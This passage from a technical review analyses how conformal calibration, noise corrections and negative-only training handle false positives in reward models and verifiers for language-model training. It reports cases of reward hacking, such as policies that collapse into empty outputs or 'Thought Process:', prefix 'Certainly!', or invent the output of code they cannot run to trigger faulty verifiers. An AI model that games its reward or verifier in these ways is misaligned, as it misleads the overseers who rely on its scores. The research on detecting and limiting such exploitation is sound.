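advantage_i = signal / (signal + noise_i) × (r_i − mean) / √signal

The first factor is close to 1 for a response with a narrow interval and close to 0 for one with a wide interval. (For normally distributed ratings, a 90% interval is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide, so the first formula makes the noise variance four times too large.)

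According to the paper, the buzzword answer's advantage falls almost to zero because its interval is wide. The formulas have a less desirable effect on the good answer. The reported advantages imply a group variance of about 44. The results below assume that the other three responses have intervals 1.6 points wide.

| Width of the buzzword answer's interval | Advantage of the good answer | Advantage of the buzzword answer |
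|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.15 | +1.66 |
| 16 | −0.22 | +0.43 |
| 20 | −0.35 | +0.18 |
| 22 or more | about 0 | about 0 |

The good answer never gets a positive advantage, because the formula still uses the unweighted mean of 9. In the middle rows, its penalty grows. In the last row, the average noise exceeds the group's variance, so the policy learns almost nothing from any of the four responses. Leaving the buzzword answer out would lower the mean to 5.3, which would put the good answer above the mean.

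The correction also works only if spurious scores come with wide intervals. The quantiles describe how much ratings vary among similar training responses, which is mostly label noise rather than epistemic uncertainty. For a response unlike any in the training data, the network extrapolates the quantiles, and the loss does not force the interval to widen. The interval also would not widen for a fault that raters consistently overlooked. An ensemble has the same problem when all its members share an error.

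### What the experiments measured

The researchers added a small network to an existing reward model and set aside 20% of each training set for calibration. The labels were helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer, overall scores in UltraFeedback and harm severity in PKU-SafeRLHF. For each method, the researchers ranked the test responses by the method's own uncertainty and measured how well it predicted the ratings of the half with the lowest uncertainty. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain, and "error" is the mean absolute error.

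| Method | HelpSteer R² | HelpSteer error | UltraFeedback R² | UltraFeedback error | PKU-SafeRLHF R² | PKU-SafeRLHF error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, no uncertainty estimate | 0.357 | 0.595 | 0.563 | 0.832 | 0.850 | 0.206 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.509 | 0.632 | 0.507 | 0.881 | 0.167 |
| Best competing method on each measure | 0.527 | 0.458 | 0.770 | 0.470 | 0.955 | 0.052 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.423 | 0.794 | 0.461 | 0.985 | 0.016 |

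UARM had the best result on every measure, although its lead was small except on PKU-SafeRLHF. Each method chose its own half, so they predicted ratings for different responses, and a method that assigns low uncertainty only to easy responses will do well. Even on the half of HelpSteer where its uncertainty was lower, UARM left about 46% of the variation unexplained. The error counts overestimates and underestimates alike, so it doesn't show how many bad responses received high scores.

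The abstract states that UARM reduces reward hacking, but the experiments include no policy training, and the limitations section leaves that evaluation to future work. The paper also doesn't report how often ratings fell inside their intervals, which would be the most direct check of the conformal step.

### Calibrating preferences instead of ratings

In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use preference data, which are more common than ratings, to calibrate the gap between two rewards. They first train a pilot policy with DPO on part of the data. On another part, they calculate how unlikely each actual verdict is under the pilot policy, and choose a threshold so that the set of plausible verdicts omits the actual one at most a fraction γ of the time. For a pair of responses A and B, this set may contain "A wins", "B wins", both or neither.

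The next step converts verdicts into rewards. A reward gap counts as plausible if it would produce a verdict in the set with probability at least 1 − γ/e. The true gap is plausible for at least a share 1 − e of pairs. Otherwise, more than a share e of pairs would each have a chance above γ/e of producing a verdict outside the set, and the overall miss rate would exceed e × γ/e = γ, which contradicts the calibration. With e = 0.30 and γ = 0.03, if the set contains only "A wins", the plausible gaps are those where A's reward exceeds B's by at least ln 9, or about 2.2.

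The final policy learns from new pairs that have no verdicts, always assuming the least favourable plausible gap. In the example, the objective for the pair is highest when the policy's implied probability that A wins is 0.9. If both verdicts are plausible, it is highest at 0.5. In ordinary DPO, as in Bradley-Terry training on single verdicts, the objective keeps rising as the implied probability that the preferred response wins approaches 1.

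The guarantee requires the Bradley-Terry model to describe people's choices correctly. If its probabilities are off by an average of Δ, the limit on the error rate rises from e to e(1 + Δ/γ). In the example, a Δ of only 0.03 doubles the limit from 0.30 to 0.60. Liu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, caution keeps the policy worse than the best one by an amount that more unlabelled pairs cannot reduce.

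The main experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and rankings of six responses from the Nectar data set. Six responses have 720 possible orders. After training, the researchers recalibrated each policy and counted how many orders it needed to keep to reach a given coverage. The new method's gains over ordinary DPO were very small. It needed 2.78% fewer orders and ranked 66.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 66.5%.

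Even an exact guarantee on reward gaps would leave F undetermined, because a gap doesn't show whether either response is good.

In *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) use conformal prediction earlier in the process, to decide how much each preference pair should count. They calibrate two sets of answers, one with 50% and one with 80% coverage, on 100 examples per dataset, and give each set a weight. A pair whose answers both belong to one set gets that set's weight, and a pair divided between the sets gets the average. They multiply each pair's loss by its weight when training a reward model or a DPO policy.

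As with the answer sets of Quach and colleagues, 80% coverage doesn't mean that 80% of the answers in a set are correct. Raising the coverage makes a set larger by admitting less typical answers, so belonging to it is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, yet Chen and colleagues treat the set with higher coverage as more reliable. In the version used for most experiments, an answer is typical if the language model often repeats it or produces others like it, so a mistake that the model makes consistently would get into the set.

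With 100 calibration examples, the true coverage of a nominal 80% set is usually between 72% and 87%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that small calibration sets can make the reliability estimates inaccurate.

Across three language models, three data sets and two training methods, the weights raised the average score by 0.31 to 1.62 points out of 100. On summaries, the weighted DPO policies beat ordinary DPO in 56% to 64% of comparisons. GPT-4o judged both tests. The results are consistent with a modest benefit from weighting, but neither test measured whether the weights identify bad answers.

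### Limiting how far a policy moves

The score that Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-Level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models*, calibrate doesn't concern quality at all. Many training algorithms use clipping, which removes the incentive to change a response's probability further once it has moved beyond a fixed band in one training step. Their method, CSPO, sets the band from recent training data. For a response of L tokens, the score is

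W = (probability under the current policy / probability under the policy that wrote it)^(1/L)

If a response of 100 tokens has become 7.4 times as likely, W is 1.02. With e = 0.10, CSPO sets the band so that about 10% of the recent scores lie outside it, and recalculates the band before each training step.

This is the only method here whose theory allows for a changing policy. The probability that a new score falls outside the band is at most

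e + 2a + 2d

where a is the discrepancy between the recorded scores and the distributions they came from, and d measures how much those distributions differ from the current one. If e is 0.10, a is 0.02 and d is 0.05, the limit is 0.24. The theory doesn't say how large a and d are. In particular, the number of recorded scores doesn't determine a, because training uses the same responses several times.

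On competition mathematics, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with CSPO answered an average of 34.1% of questions correctly, versus 33.4% for the same kind of training with a fixed band. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, its success rate was 64.1%, about 11 percentage points above the next best method. All the rewards came from exact checks of the answer or the environment.

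Clipping can slow the damage from a false positive because a bad output with a high reward gains less probability in each step. But the band applies equally to good and bad outputs, and later steps can keep raising the bad output's probability. Yang and colleagues state that their results don't establish any improvement in reward.

### Deciding when to ask a better judge

Conformal calibration can also determine when to pass a decision from a cheap judge to a more reliable one. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) pairs a Primary model with a more cautious Guardian, which may be another model or a human expert. The Primary scores all the answers, and the system returns the highest-scoring one if no other answer scores within λ of it. Otherwise, the Guardian chooses among the answers within λ of the highest score.

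Suppose the Primary scores three answers 0.80, 0.75 and 0.30, and the Guardian would score them 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6. With λ = 0.04, the system returns the first answer without running the Guardian. The loss is the Guardian's highest score over all the answers minus its highest score over those within λ of the Primary's top score, here 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. With λ = 0.10, the Guardian scores the first two answers, the system returns the second, and the loss is 0.

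The calibration uses conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction from the frequency of an error to its average size. For losses between 0 and 1, the developer chooses the smallest λ that satisfies

[n / (n + 1)] × average loss + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ e

The expected loss on a new prompt is then at most e. With 399 calibration prompts and e = 0.05, the average loss on those prompts must be at most about 0.048.

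This loss compares an answer with the best one available. If all three answers are bad and the system returns the least bad one, the loss is 0, so the guarantee doesn't limit how often the system returns bad answers. The loss also depends on the Guardian's scores, so if the Guardian is a reward model that overvalues confident wording, a confident wrong answer can count as a safe choice.

Overman and Bayati compare their rule with Cascaded Selective Evaluation, a 2025 method by Jung and colleagues for language models that judge pairs of answers. Each judge gives a verdict and a confidence, and the pair goes to the next judge if the confidence is below a calibrated threshold. The method guarantees a limit on how often the resulting verdict disagrees with the majority of human annotators.

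This method is the most directly applicable of those discussed here to a reward model trained on preferences. It requires human verdicts for calibration, and estimating the confidence takes many calls to each judge to simulate different annotators. Limiting disagreement does not limit F, because a verdict can agree with the majority when both answers are bad.

### Optimised outputs are not exchangeable with calibration outputs

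Developers usually collect calibration outputs before policy training. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those whose scores are too high, so outputs from the trained policy are not exchangeable with the calibration outputs. A conformal interval is most likely to miss the true rating when the score is too high.

If the new policy makes no response more than M times as probable as the calibration policy did, then for a fixed reward model and fixed intervals, the miss rate can rise by at most a factor of M, from e to Me. With e = 0.10, this bound reaches 100% at M = 10 and no longer guarantees anything.

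Choosing the best of n responses gives M = n in the worst case, so ten candidates are enough to lose a 90% guarantee. Training can be much worse. If each token of a 200-token response becomes 1% more likely, the whole response becomes 7.3 times as likely, and at 5% per token the factor exceeds 17,000. Clipping the average change per token doesn't prevent this, because 1.01 and 1.05 are both close to 1. Actual coverage may stay well above these worst-case limits, but measuring it requires ratings of the new outputs.

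One option is weighted conformal prediction, introduced by Tibshirani and colleagues in 2019, which weights each calibration example by how much more common it is under the new conditions than under the old ones. With language models, the developer can at least compute a response's probability under both the old and new policies. The method assumes that a given response would still get the same rating, which is reasonable if the raters and their instructions stay the same.

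The difficulty is that a few examples soon carry most of the weight. A standard measure of how many equally weighted examples n weighted ones are worth is

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

If the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, a thousand calibration responses have an effective sample size of about 18. That is fewer than the 19 responses that a 5% error rate requires without weighting. Weighting also can't help with kinds of responses that the calibration set doesn't contain.

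Another reply is to recalibrate during training. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, changes the error rate used to set the threshold after each new case:

e_next = e_now + η × (e − miss)

Here η is a small step size, and miss is 1 if the true rating fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With e = 0.10 and η = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which widens later intervals, and a hit raises it by 0.001. Nine hits balance one miss, so over a long run about 10% of cases are misses, even without exchangeability. Because this is an average over time, errors can still cluster when the policy first starts exploiting the reward model. Each update also needs the true rating of a current output, so people have to keep labelling outputs during training. CSPO can recalibrate continuously only because its score requires no human label.

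*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* compares its method, UARM, with a weighted and an adaptive conformal method. On HelpSteer, the weighted method had an R² of 0.438 and the adaptive method 0.476, while UARM had 0.543. This comparison doesn't test how well either method handles distribution shift, because the test responses came from the same data set as the calibration responses. The paper leaves adaptive calibration for future work, and Liu and colleagues leave the extension of their method to training on fresh outputs for future work too.

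*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) provides more direct evidence from multiple-choice questions. Hu and Su calibrated language models that answered alone, then tested them on the same kind of questions after showing them unanimous wrong answers attributed to other models. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. Weighting by how common each question was had no effect, because the questions hadn't changed. Recalibrating under the new conditions restored 90% coverage, but a system that acted only when a single answer remained plausible then acted on 3.6% of questions, down from 44.6%.

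This experiment only partly resembles policy training. There, a fixed reward model always gives the same response the same score and only the responses change, so weighting is more likely to work than it was in this experiment. The experiment more closely resembles using a reward model that developers retrain between rounds, or a language model judge whose scores depend on what else is in its prompt. The drawback of recalibration probably applies more widely, because better calibration can't make a poor score more informative and can only widen the intervals or send more cases to a person.

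The table compares the methods by the labels they need and the errors they limit.

| Method | Calibration labels | Error limited | Is F bounded? | Does the guarantee survive a changing policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* | Ratings of single responses, both good and bad | A rating outside its interval | Only by e/(1 − q), and only if acceptance depends on the interval's lower end | No |
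| Liu and colleagues | Preferences or rankings | A reward gap outside its plausible set | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | 100 examples per data set | A set with no correct answer | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues | None, only recorded changes in probability | A change outside the clipping band | No | Yes, but with added terms of unknown size |
| Overman and Bayati | The Guardian's scores | The average shortfall from the Guardian's best option | No | No |
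| Cascaded Selective Evaluation | Human preferences | A verdict that disagrees with the human majority | No | No |

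## How optimisation and selection raise the share of false positives

Conformal guarantees and measured false positive rates both become less reliable once the policy changes. Suppose a developer has labelled some bad outputs and found that the reward model accepts 95% of good outputs (T = 0.95) and 5% of bad ones (F = 0.05). If good outputs are rare, most accepted outputs may still be bad. F can also rise, because training and selection favour the bad outputs that the reward model accepts.

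### When good outputs are rare

If 30% of the policy's answers are right, precision (qT/A) is 0.285/0.320, or 89%. If only 2% are right, it is 0.019/0.068, or 28%.

Real verifiers show the same effect. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, checked programs written by a small Qwen model against each problem's public tests. The tests passed 12% of the wrong programs on TACO and 11% on LiveCodeBench, two sets of programming problems. But 65% of the accepted programs were wrong on TACO, compared with 24% on LiveCodeBench. These figures imply that about 6% of the model's programs were right on TACO and about 25% on LiveCodeBench.

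Sampling until the verifier accepts something doesn't help, because each accepted answer has the same 28% chance of being right, however many rejected answers came before it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that draws N answers and submits a random one of those the verifier accepts, or nothing if it accepts none. The chance of submitting a right answer is

precision × (1 − (1 − A)^N)

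where A is the acceptance rate, 0.068 in the harder case.

| Answers drawn, N | Submits a right answer | Submits a wrong answer | Submits a right answer if F were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| 10 | 14% | 36% | 17% |
| 100 | 28% | 72% | 85% |

The paper proves that with N draws, false positives lower the chance of success by at most N × F. With few draws, the verifier therefore performs almost as well as one that never accepts a wrong answer. A test with ten draws would barely reveal the 28% ceiling.

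In practice, some tasks are easier than others, which makes the share of wrong answers among those accepted grow with the number of attempts. Suppose F is 0.05 and half the tasks are easy, with 50% of answers right, while the other half are hard, with 2% right. Of the answers accepted on the first attempt, 13% are wrong, since most come from easy tasks. If the system keeps trying until it has an accepted answer for every task, 39% of the accepted answers are wrong.

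In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) observed this growth on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. They used its original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests as the ground truth. (Their "false positive rate" is what this report calls the false discovery rate.) Among the programs that passed the original tests, a larger share were wrong when the model was weaker. A weak model cannot catch up with a strong one through more attempts if its accepted answers are right less often than the strong model's first attempts. This was true of several of the models they tested when compared with GPT-4o.

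They also calculated how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good. At that ratio, an accepted program is worth submitting only if it has at least an 80% chance of being right. For all four models in that comparison, the best number of attempts was five or fewer, even if computation was free. Those models are old now, but the argument doesn't depend on the model.

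Mathematics has a similar problem. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a gap between automatic and manual grading at every number of samples tested, and found that false positives were more common on harder benchmarks.

### How selection changes F

The calculations so far keep F fixed, which is only correct if the policy's mistakes stay the same. Suppose 1% of the policy's bad outputs are of a kind that the reward model accepts 90% of the time, for example because they contain a phrase it overvalues. It accepts 1% of the rest. Then

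F = 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.9%

If training shifts the policy until 30% of its bad outputs are of that kind, F is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.01, or 28%. The reward model still gives each output the same score as before.

Such a shift can happen quickly. Suppose a developer keeps only the accepted outputs, retrains the policy to reproduce exactly that mix, and repeats. The table starts from the 1.9% above, with T = 0.95, for an easy set of prompts (30% of outputs good) and a very hard one (0.1% good).

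| Rounds of selection | F, both sets | Wrong among accepted, easy prompts | Wrong among accepted, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 4.4% | 95% |
| 1 | 43% | 2.1% | 90% |
| 2 | 89% | 1.9% | 89% |

F rises equally fast in both sets, because selection removes the bad outputs that the reward model can recognise and leaves the others. This does no harm on the easy prompts, since good outputs become more common too. On the hard prompts, 89% of all outputs exploit the reward model after two rounds. The reward model accepts good outputs slightly more often than exploiting ones (95% compared with 90%), but good outputs are so much rarer at the start that they would need 43 rounds to become equally common.

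A high F after training is therefore not by itself a sign of harm. But F measured before training is a poor guide to F afterwards, so a developer who put the original 1.9% into the precision formula for a later policy would get the wrong precision.

Evidence from real models is scarcer because it requires knowing, throughout training, which outputs are bad. Egashira and colleagues used sums of decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, against a deliberately faulty verifier while a perfect verifier recorded whether each answer was correct. When the faulty verifier also accepted answers close to the correct one, F rose to nearly 1 by about step 50 of 500. After that, almost every answer earned the full reward, so the policy had nothing left to learn from and stopped improving.

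F can also rise when nobody trains against the verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a verifier that judged answers without a reference solution. As the model writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17%, so F rose from 0.32 to 0.83, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot.

### Why random errors mostly slow learning

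Many analyses of imperfect verifiers assume that errors depend only on whether an output is correct. Let r* be 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one, and let r be the verifier's verdict. A good output gets r = 1 with probability T and a bad one with probability F, so the average verdict is

E[r | r*] = F + (T − F) × r*

The false positive rate F adds the same constant to every output's expected reward. GRPO cancels this constant by subtracting the mean reward of a group of responses. This leaves differences in true reward multiplied by T − F (Youden's index), where T is the true positive rate. A verifier with T = 0.95 and F = 0.05 therefore retains 90% of the difference in reward between good and bad outputs.

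Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the consequences for GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The average advantage of a good output exceeds that of a bad one by

(T − F) / √(A(1 − A))

If T is above F, the share of bad outputs shrinks towards zero. If T equals F, training has no systematic effect, and if T is below F, the share grows until bad outputs dominate. In the idealised model, as long as T stays above F, noise changes how long the policy takes to learn but not where it ends up. The policy must occasionally produce a good output, since training can't amplify what never occurs. Experiments on Python programming with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and artificially flipped rewards showed the same change of direction at T = F.

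The denominator helps explain why false positives can do more harm than false negatives at the same T − F. Suppose 2% of outputs are good. With a perfect verifier, the difference in advantage is 7.1. A verifier that rejects a tenth of the good outputs lowers it to 6.8, but one that accepts a tenth of the bad outputs lowers it to 2.8, because the wrongly accepted outputs greatly outnumber the good ones. When 98% of outputs are good, false negatives lower the difference more. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the Python experiments, the policy reached 20.8% accuracy with clean rewards. With T − F = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when the errors were mainly false negatives and 14.6% when they were mainly false positives.

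The same analysis shows that, under GRPO, a kind of output becomes more common if the verifier accepts it at a rate above A, the acceptance rate across all the policy's outputs. When errors are random, the verifier accepts every kind of bad output at the rate F, which is below A whenever T exceeds F, so all of them become less common. When errors aren't random, the verifier can accept one kind of bad output more often than A. In the earlier example with 30% good outputs, A is 0.30, but the verifier accepts the exploiting kind 90% of the time. That kind therefore becomes more common at first, even though Youden's index (T − F) is 0.93.

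### Correcting rewards for known error rates

If the error rates are known, a developer can try to undo the noise. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections. The backward correction replaces the verdict r with

(r − F) / (T − F)

With T = 0.8 and F = 0.1, an accepted output gets a corrected reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A good output then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a bad one averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, which are the true rewards. This correction requires knowing both T and F, and it magnifies chance variation when they are close together because it divides by T − F.

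The forward correction gives an accepted output the weight 1 − T and a rejected one the weight −T, which are +0.2 and −0.8 when T = 0.8. Good outputs average zero and bad ones average −(T − F), so the expected update pushes only against bad outputs. The correction requires only T, which a developer can estimate from a representative sample of good outputs, so it is one of the few methods in this area that suit a developer without negative examples. However, it doesn't estimate F, and it relies on F being the same for all bad outputs. If the verifier accepts some kind of bad output with probability a, the average weight for that kind is a − T. With a = 0.9, this is +0.1, so the correction rewards that kind of bad output more than a good output.

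Under the noise model, neither correction changes the average direction of the policy update. Both subtract a constant from the verdict, and the backward one also divides by a constant. Egashira and colleagues describe the fix as equivalent to changing the learning rate. GRPO's normalisation would cancel such a change, so Cai and colleagues insert the corrected weights after that step. Some of the measured benefit may come from bypassing the normalisation.

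The corrections helped in their experiments. With artificial noise of F = 0.1 and T = 0.8, models trained with either correction came close to those trained on clean rewards. To test the corrections on real errors, the researchers used a rule-based answer checker as the main verifier, which often rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. They sent a random sample of its rejections to a small language model and estimated T from the share that the model overturned. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

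| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.3% | 45.2% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6% | 50.8% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| Language model as judge | 27.0% | 49.6% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Checker, with some rejections overturned | 30.1% | 51.2% | 14.1% | 39.3% |
| Checker, with forward correction | 33.7% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 43.1% |

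The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points to the checker's results. Using a language model as the judge gave worse results than using the checker for every policy, and left Llama below its starting point. Overturning rejections without the correction lowered accuracy in three of four cases. Both results would be expected if the language model accepted wrong answers, but the experiment didn't measure whether it did. The estimate of T assumes that every answer the checker accepts is correct.

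Another experiment broke the assumption of constant error rates by setting T to 0.95 for some answer formats and 0.55 for others, while F stayed at 0.2. Average accuracy was 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. This supports the corrections against false negatives that depend on format, but because F didn't vary, it doesn't test them against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi found no such test for either correction, and they cite a study in which the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. The wrong labels in that study came from the model's own mistakes.

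### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi conclude in their survey that the structure of verifier errors matters more than how often they occur. Policies can tolerate many random errors. In one study, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with rewards flipped on 40% of questions still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% on clean rewards. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, where T − F is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Random errors can also lower final accuracy if training ends early or includes a KL penalty.

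False positives do much more harm when the policy can trigger them. One language model judge wrongly accepted phrases that open a line of reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became just "Thought Process:". Another judge could accept empty outputs as correct, and 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into producing empty outputs.

Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments show that two verifiers with the same type of fault can have very different effects. Each faulty verifier accepted any output that contained a particular word. A perfect verifier led to 85.6% accuracy. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to begin with "Certainly!" and then calculate as before, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write code that it couldn't run and invent the output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

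To explain the difference, the researchers compute a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average true advantage of the outputs that contain it. A positive value means outputs with the trigger tend to be better than average. In further tests with three-word phrases, common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common triggers with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear. Calculating the conditional advantage requires true labels, so a developer without them can't use it to predict collapse.

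A lower initial F doesn't guarantee a better outcome. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted answers close to the correct one so that it accepted errors on only one side, either too high or too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, which lowered the initial F. But the policies did worse, especially OLMo, probably because the one-sided reward pushed all their answers in one direction.

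False negatives were less harmful even in an extreme case. A verifier that rejected every answer in English had a T near zero at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. T therefore changed during training, as F does in other experiments. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes how false negatives can still lower accuracy in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program or another model checks each answer. Suppose 40% of answers are correct, but the verifier rejects half of those because of their style. If training raises the accepted correct answers from 20% to 30% of all answers but cuts the rejected correct ones from 20% to 5%, accuracy falls to 35% while the acceptance rate can rise.

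Training does not always amplify systematic errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained three families of models on unit tests with natural gaps. False positives did not become more common in any of them, and Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on new problems was unaffected. Close to half of the reward for programs that failed stricter tests went to programs with real bugs, so there was harm, but it was confined to particular tasks. A policy can use a phrase that a judge overvalues on any task, but it learns little from a gap in one task's tests that would work on other tasks.

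The survey's evidence is also limited, because 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model, and one such model may have seen some of the test problems before. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. The noise model predicts no gain from random rewards, since T equals F. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the result makes high accuracy after training on noisy rewards weaker evidence that the verifier was adequate.

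### When a cheap verifier is enough

Open-ended answers need a different kind of check, and cheap verifiers can work well for them. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. Each question has a list of criteria with positive or negative weights, and a language model checks which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of all positive weights.

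An error on a negative criterion can make a bad answer score as a good one. Suppose an answer meets one criterion worth 5 points, misses one worth 3 and contains a dangerous recommendation worth −4. Its reward should be 1/8, but it is 5/8 if the verifier overlooks the recommendation. The verifier's error rate on criteria is therefore not the same as F for whole answers.

The researchers screened 52 language models as verifiers and chose 12 for training. Three expensive models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) were the references for measuring each verifier's agreement and scoring the trained policies. Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model, scored on average 1.0 percentage point below those trained with the best verifier tested. Grading with Gemma cost 98.8% less than grading with the references. A cheaper selection rule saved 99.7% but lost 2.7 points on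 average and 6.2 points on the full medical test.

Agreement with the references did not reliably identify the best verifier. The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision with T:

F1 = 2 × precision × T / (precision + T)

On the hard medical questions, the verifiers Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76. The 8-billion-parameter policy trained with Gemma was among the best, but the same policy trained with Qwen3 8B scored lower than before training. F1 doesn't determine F. If an answer meets half of the criteria, an F1 of 0.76 is compatible with T = 0.76 and F = 0.24, but also with T = 0.95 and F = 0.55. Verifiers with the same F could also make different kinds of error. Qwen3 8B was the same model as the policy, so it may have been unable to detect the policy's typical mistakes, but the study didn't investigate the cause.

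Plesner and colleagues selected Gemma 4 26B after seeing the training results, so another developer couldn't use the same method to pick a verifier before training. They state that the results don't mean verifiers are interchangeable, and very weak ones did harm training. They measured agreement on a fixed set of answers rather than on the policy's changing outputs, and they didn't train any policy with a reference model as verifier. If all three reference models missed the same fault, the policies' scores wouldn't reveal it. The study supports using cheap verifiers as a practical choice but gives no limit on F.

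### Learning only from rejections

Another approach is to avoid rewarding accepted outputs. Xu and colleagues study what they call one-sided verifiability, where a check's rejections are reliable but its acceptances are not. For example, a program that fails a correct unit test is wrong, but one that passes may still have bugs. Before training, they measured how reliable both acceptances and rejections were, using answers from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

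| Problems | Verifier | Bad among rejected | Bad among accepted | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | Public tests | 100% | 21% | 9% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Checks of format and simple constraints | 100% | 73% | 65% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The same language model, looking for errors | 96% | 46% | 88% |

This is the reverse of having only positive examples. The developer has trustworthy negatives, and the accepted outputs form an unlabelled pool. Xu and colleagues' method, Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), makes rejected outputs less likely and never directly rewards accepted ones. The loss for a rejected output y is

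(2/β) × log(1 + exp(β × Δ)), where Δ = log(probability of y under the current policy / probability under the original policy)

and β sets how quickly the pressure fades. With β = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to the log probability is 1 at the start and 0.18 once the output has become a tenth as likely. This stops training from pushing endlessly against outputs that are already rare.

Lowering the probability of some outputs doesn't determine which others become more likely. NOPO therefore multiplies the loss by the share of the 16 responses to a prompt that the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts 4, the other 12 get a weight of 0.25. If it accepts none, the prompt has no effect.

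The main measure was pass@16, the share of problems solved by at least one of 16 attempts. Averaged over five benchmarks, it rose from 46.9% to 52.9% with NOPO and to 48.9% with GRPO. GRPO did better with a single attempt. On CodeContests, it raised accuracy from 25.0% to 37.2%, while NOPO reached 26.9%. With 512 attempts, NOPO found a right program for 67.0% of problems, GRPO for 48.5% and the untrained model for 51.1%. GRPO had made the model better at its usual solutions and less likely to find unusual ones.

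The gain in pass@16 is useful only to someone who can recognise the right response among the 16, and this setting has no reliable way to do that. NOPO also doesn't keep F low. Suppose 16 responses include 4 good ones, 4 bad ones that pass and 8 bad ones that fail. F is 4/12, or 33%. If training removes all 8 failures and keeps the other two groups in the same proportion, every remaining bad response passes, so F rises to 100%. Half of the accepted responses are bad both before and after. NOPO may still have an advantage over GRPO, because it doesn't directly reinforce a shortcut each time it passes. Xu and colleagues reported verifier errors only before training, so their results don't show how F changed.

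### Why the findings differ

Most of these results are compatible once we account for the kind of error the verifier made and how long training lasted. Random errors on single outputs give the policy nothing to exploit, so it can learn despite a high F. The damage from systematic errors depends on whether the policy finds a trigger that the verifier accepts often enough. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy in Egashira and colleagues' experiments didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. An ensemble penalty can reduce the reward for a trigger only if the ensemble's members disagree about it.

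Finding a trigger also takes time. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers gave judges eight artificial biases. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. With a faulty checker for logic problems, the reward and the true results began to diverge at about step 250, so a study that stopped at step 200 would have found the checker good enough. A reward model that works for best-of-n selection may likewise fail in training, which changes the outputs much more.

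Using a perfect verifier on some training steps affects the outcome of training more than it affects F. When Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth step, policies that had previously stalled mostly recovered. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases, F on the faulty verifier's steps still rose to 1, because the policy learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning.

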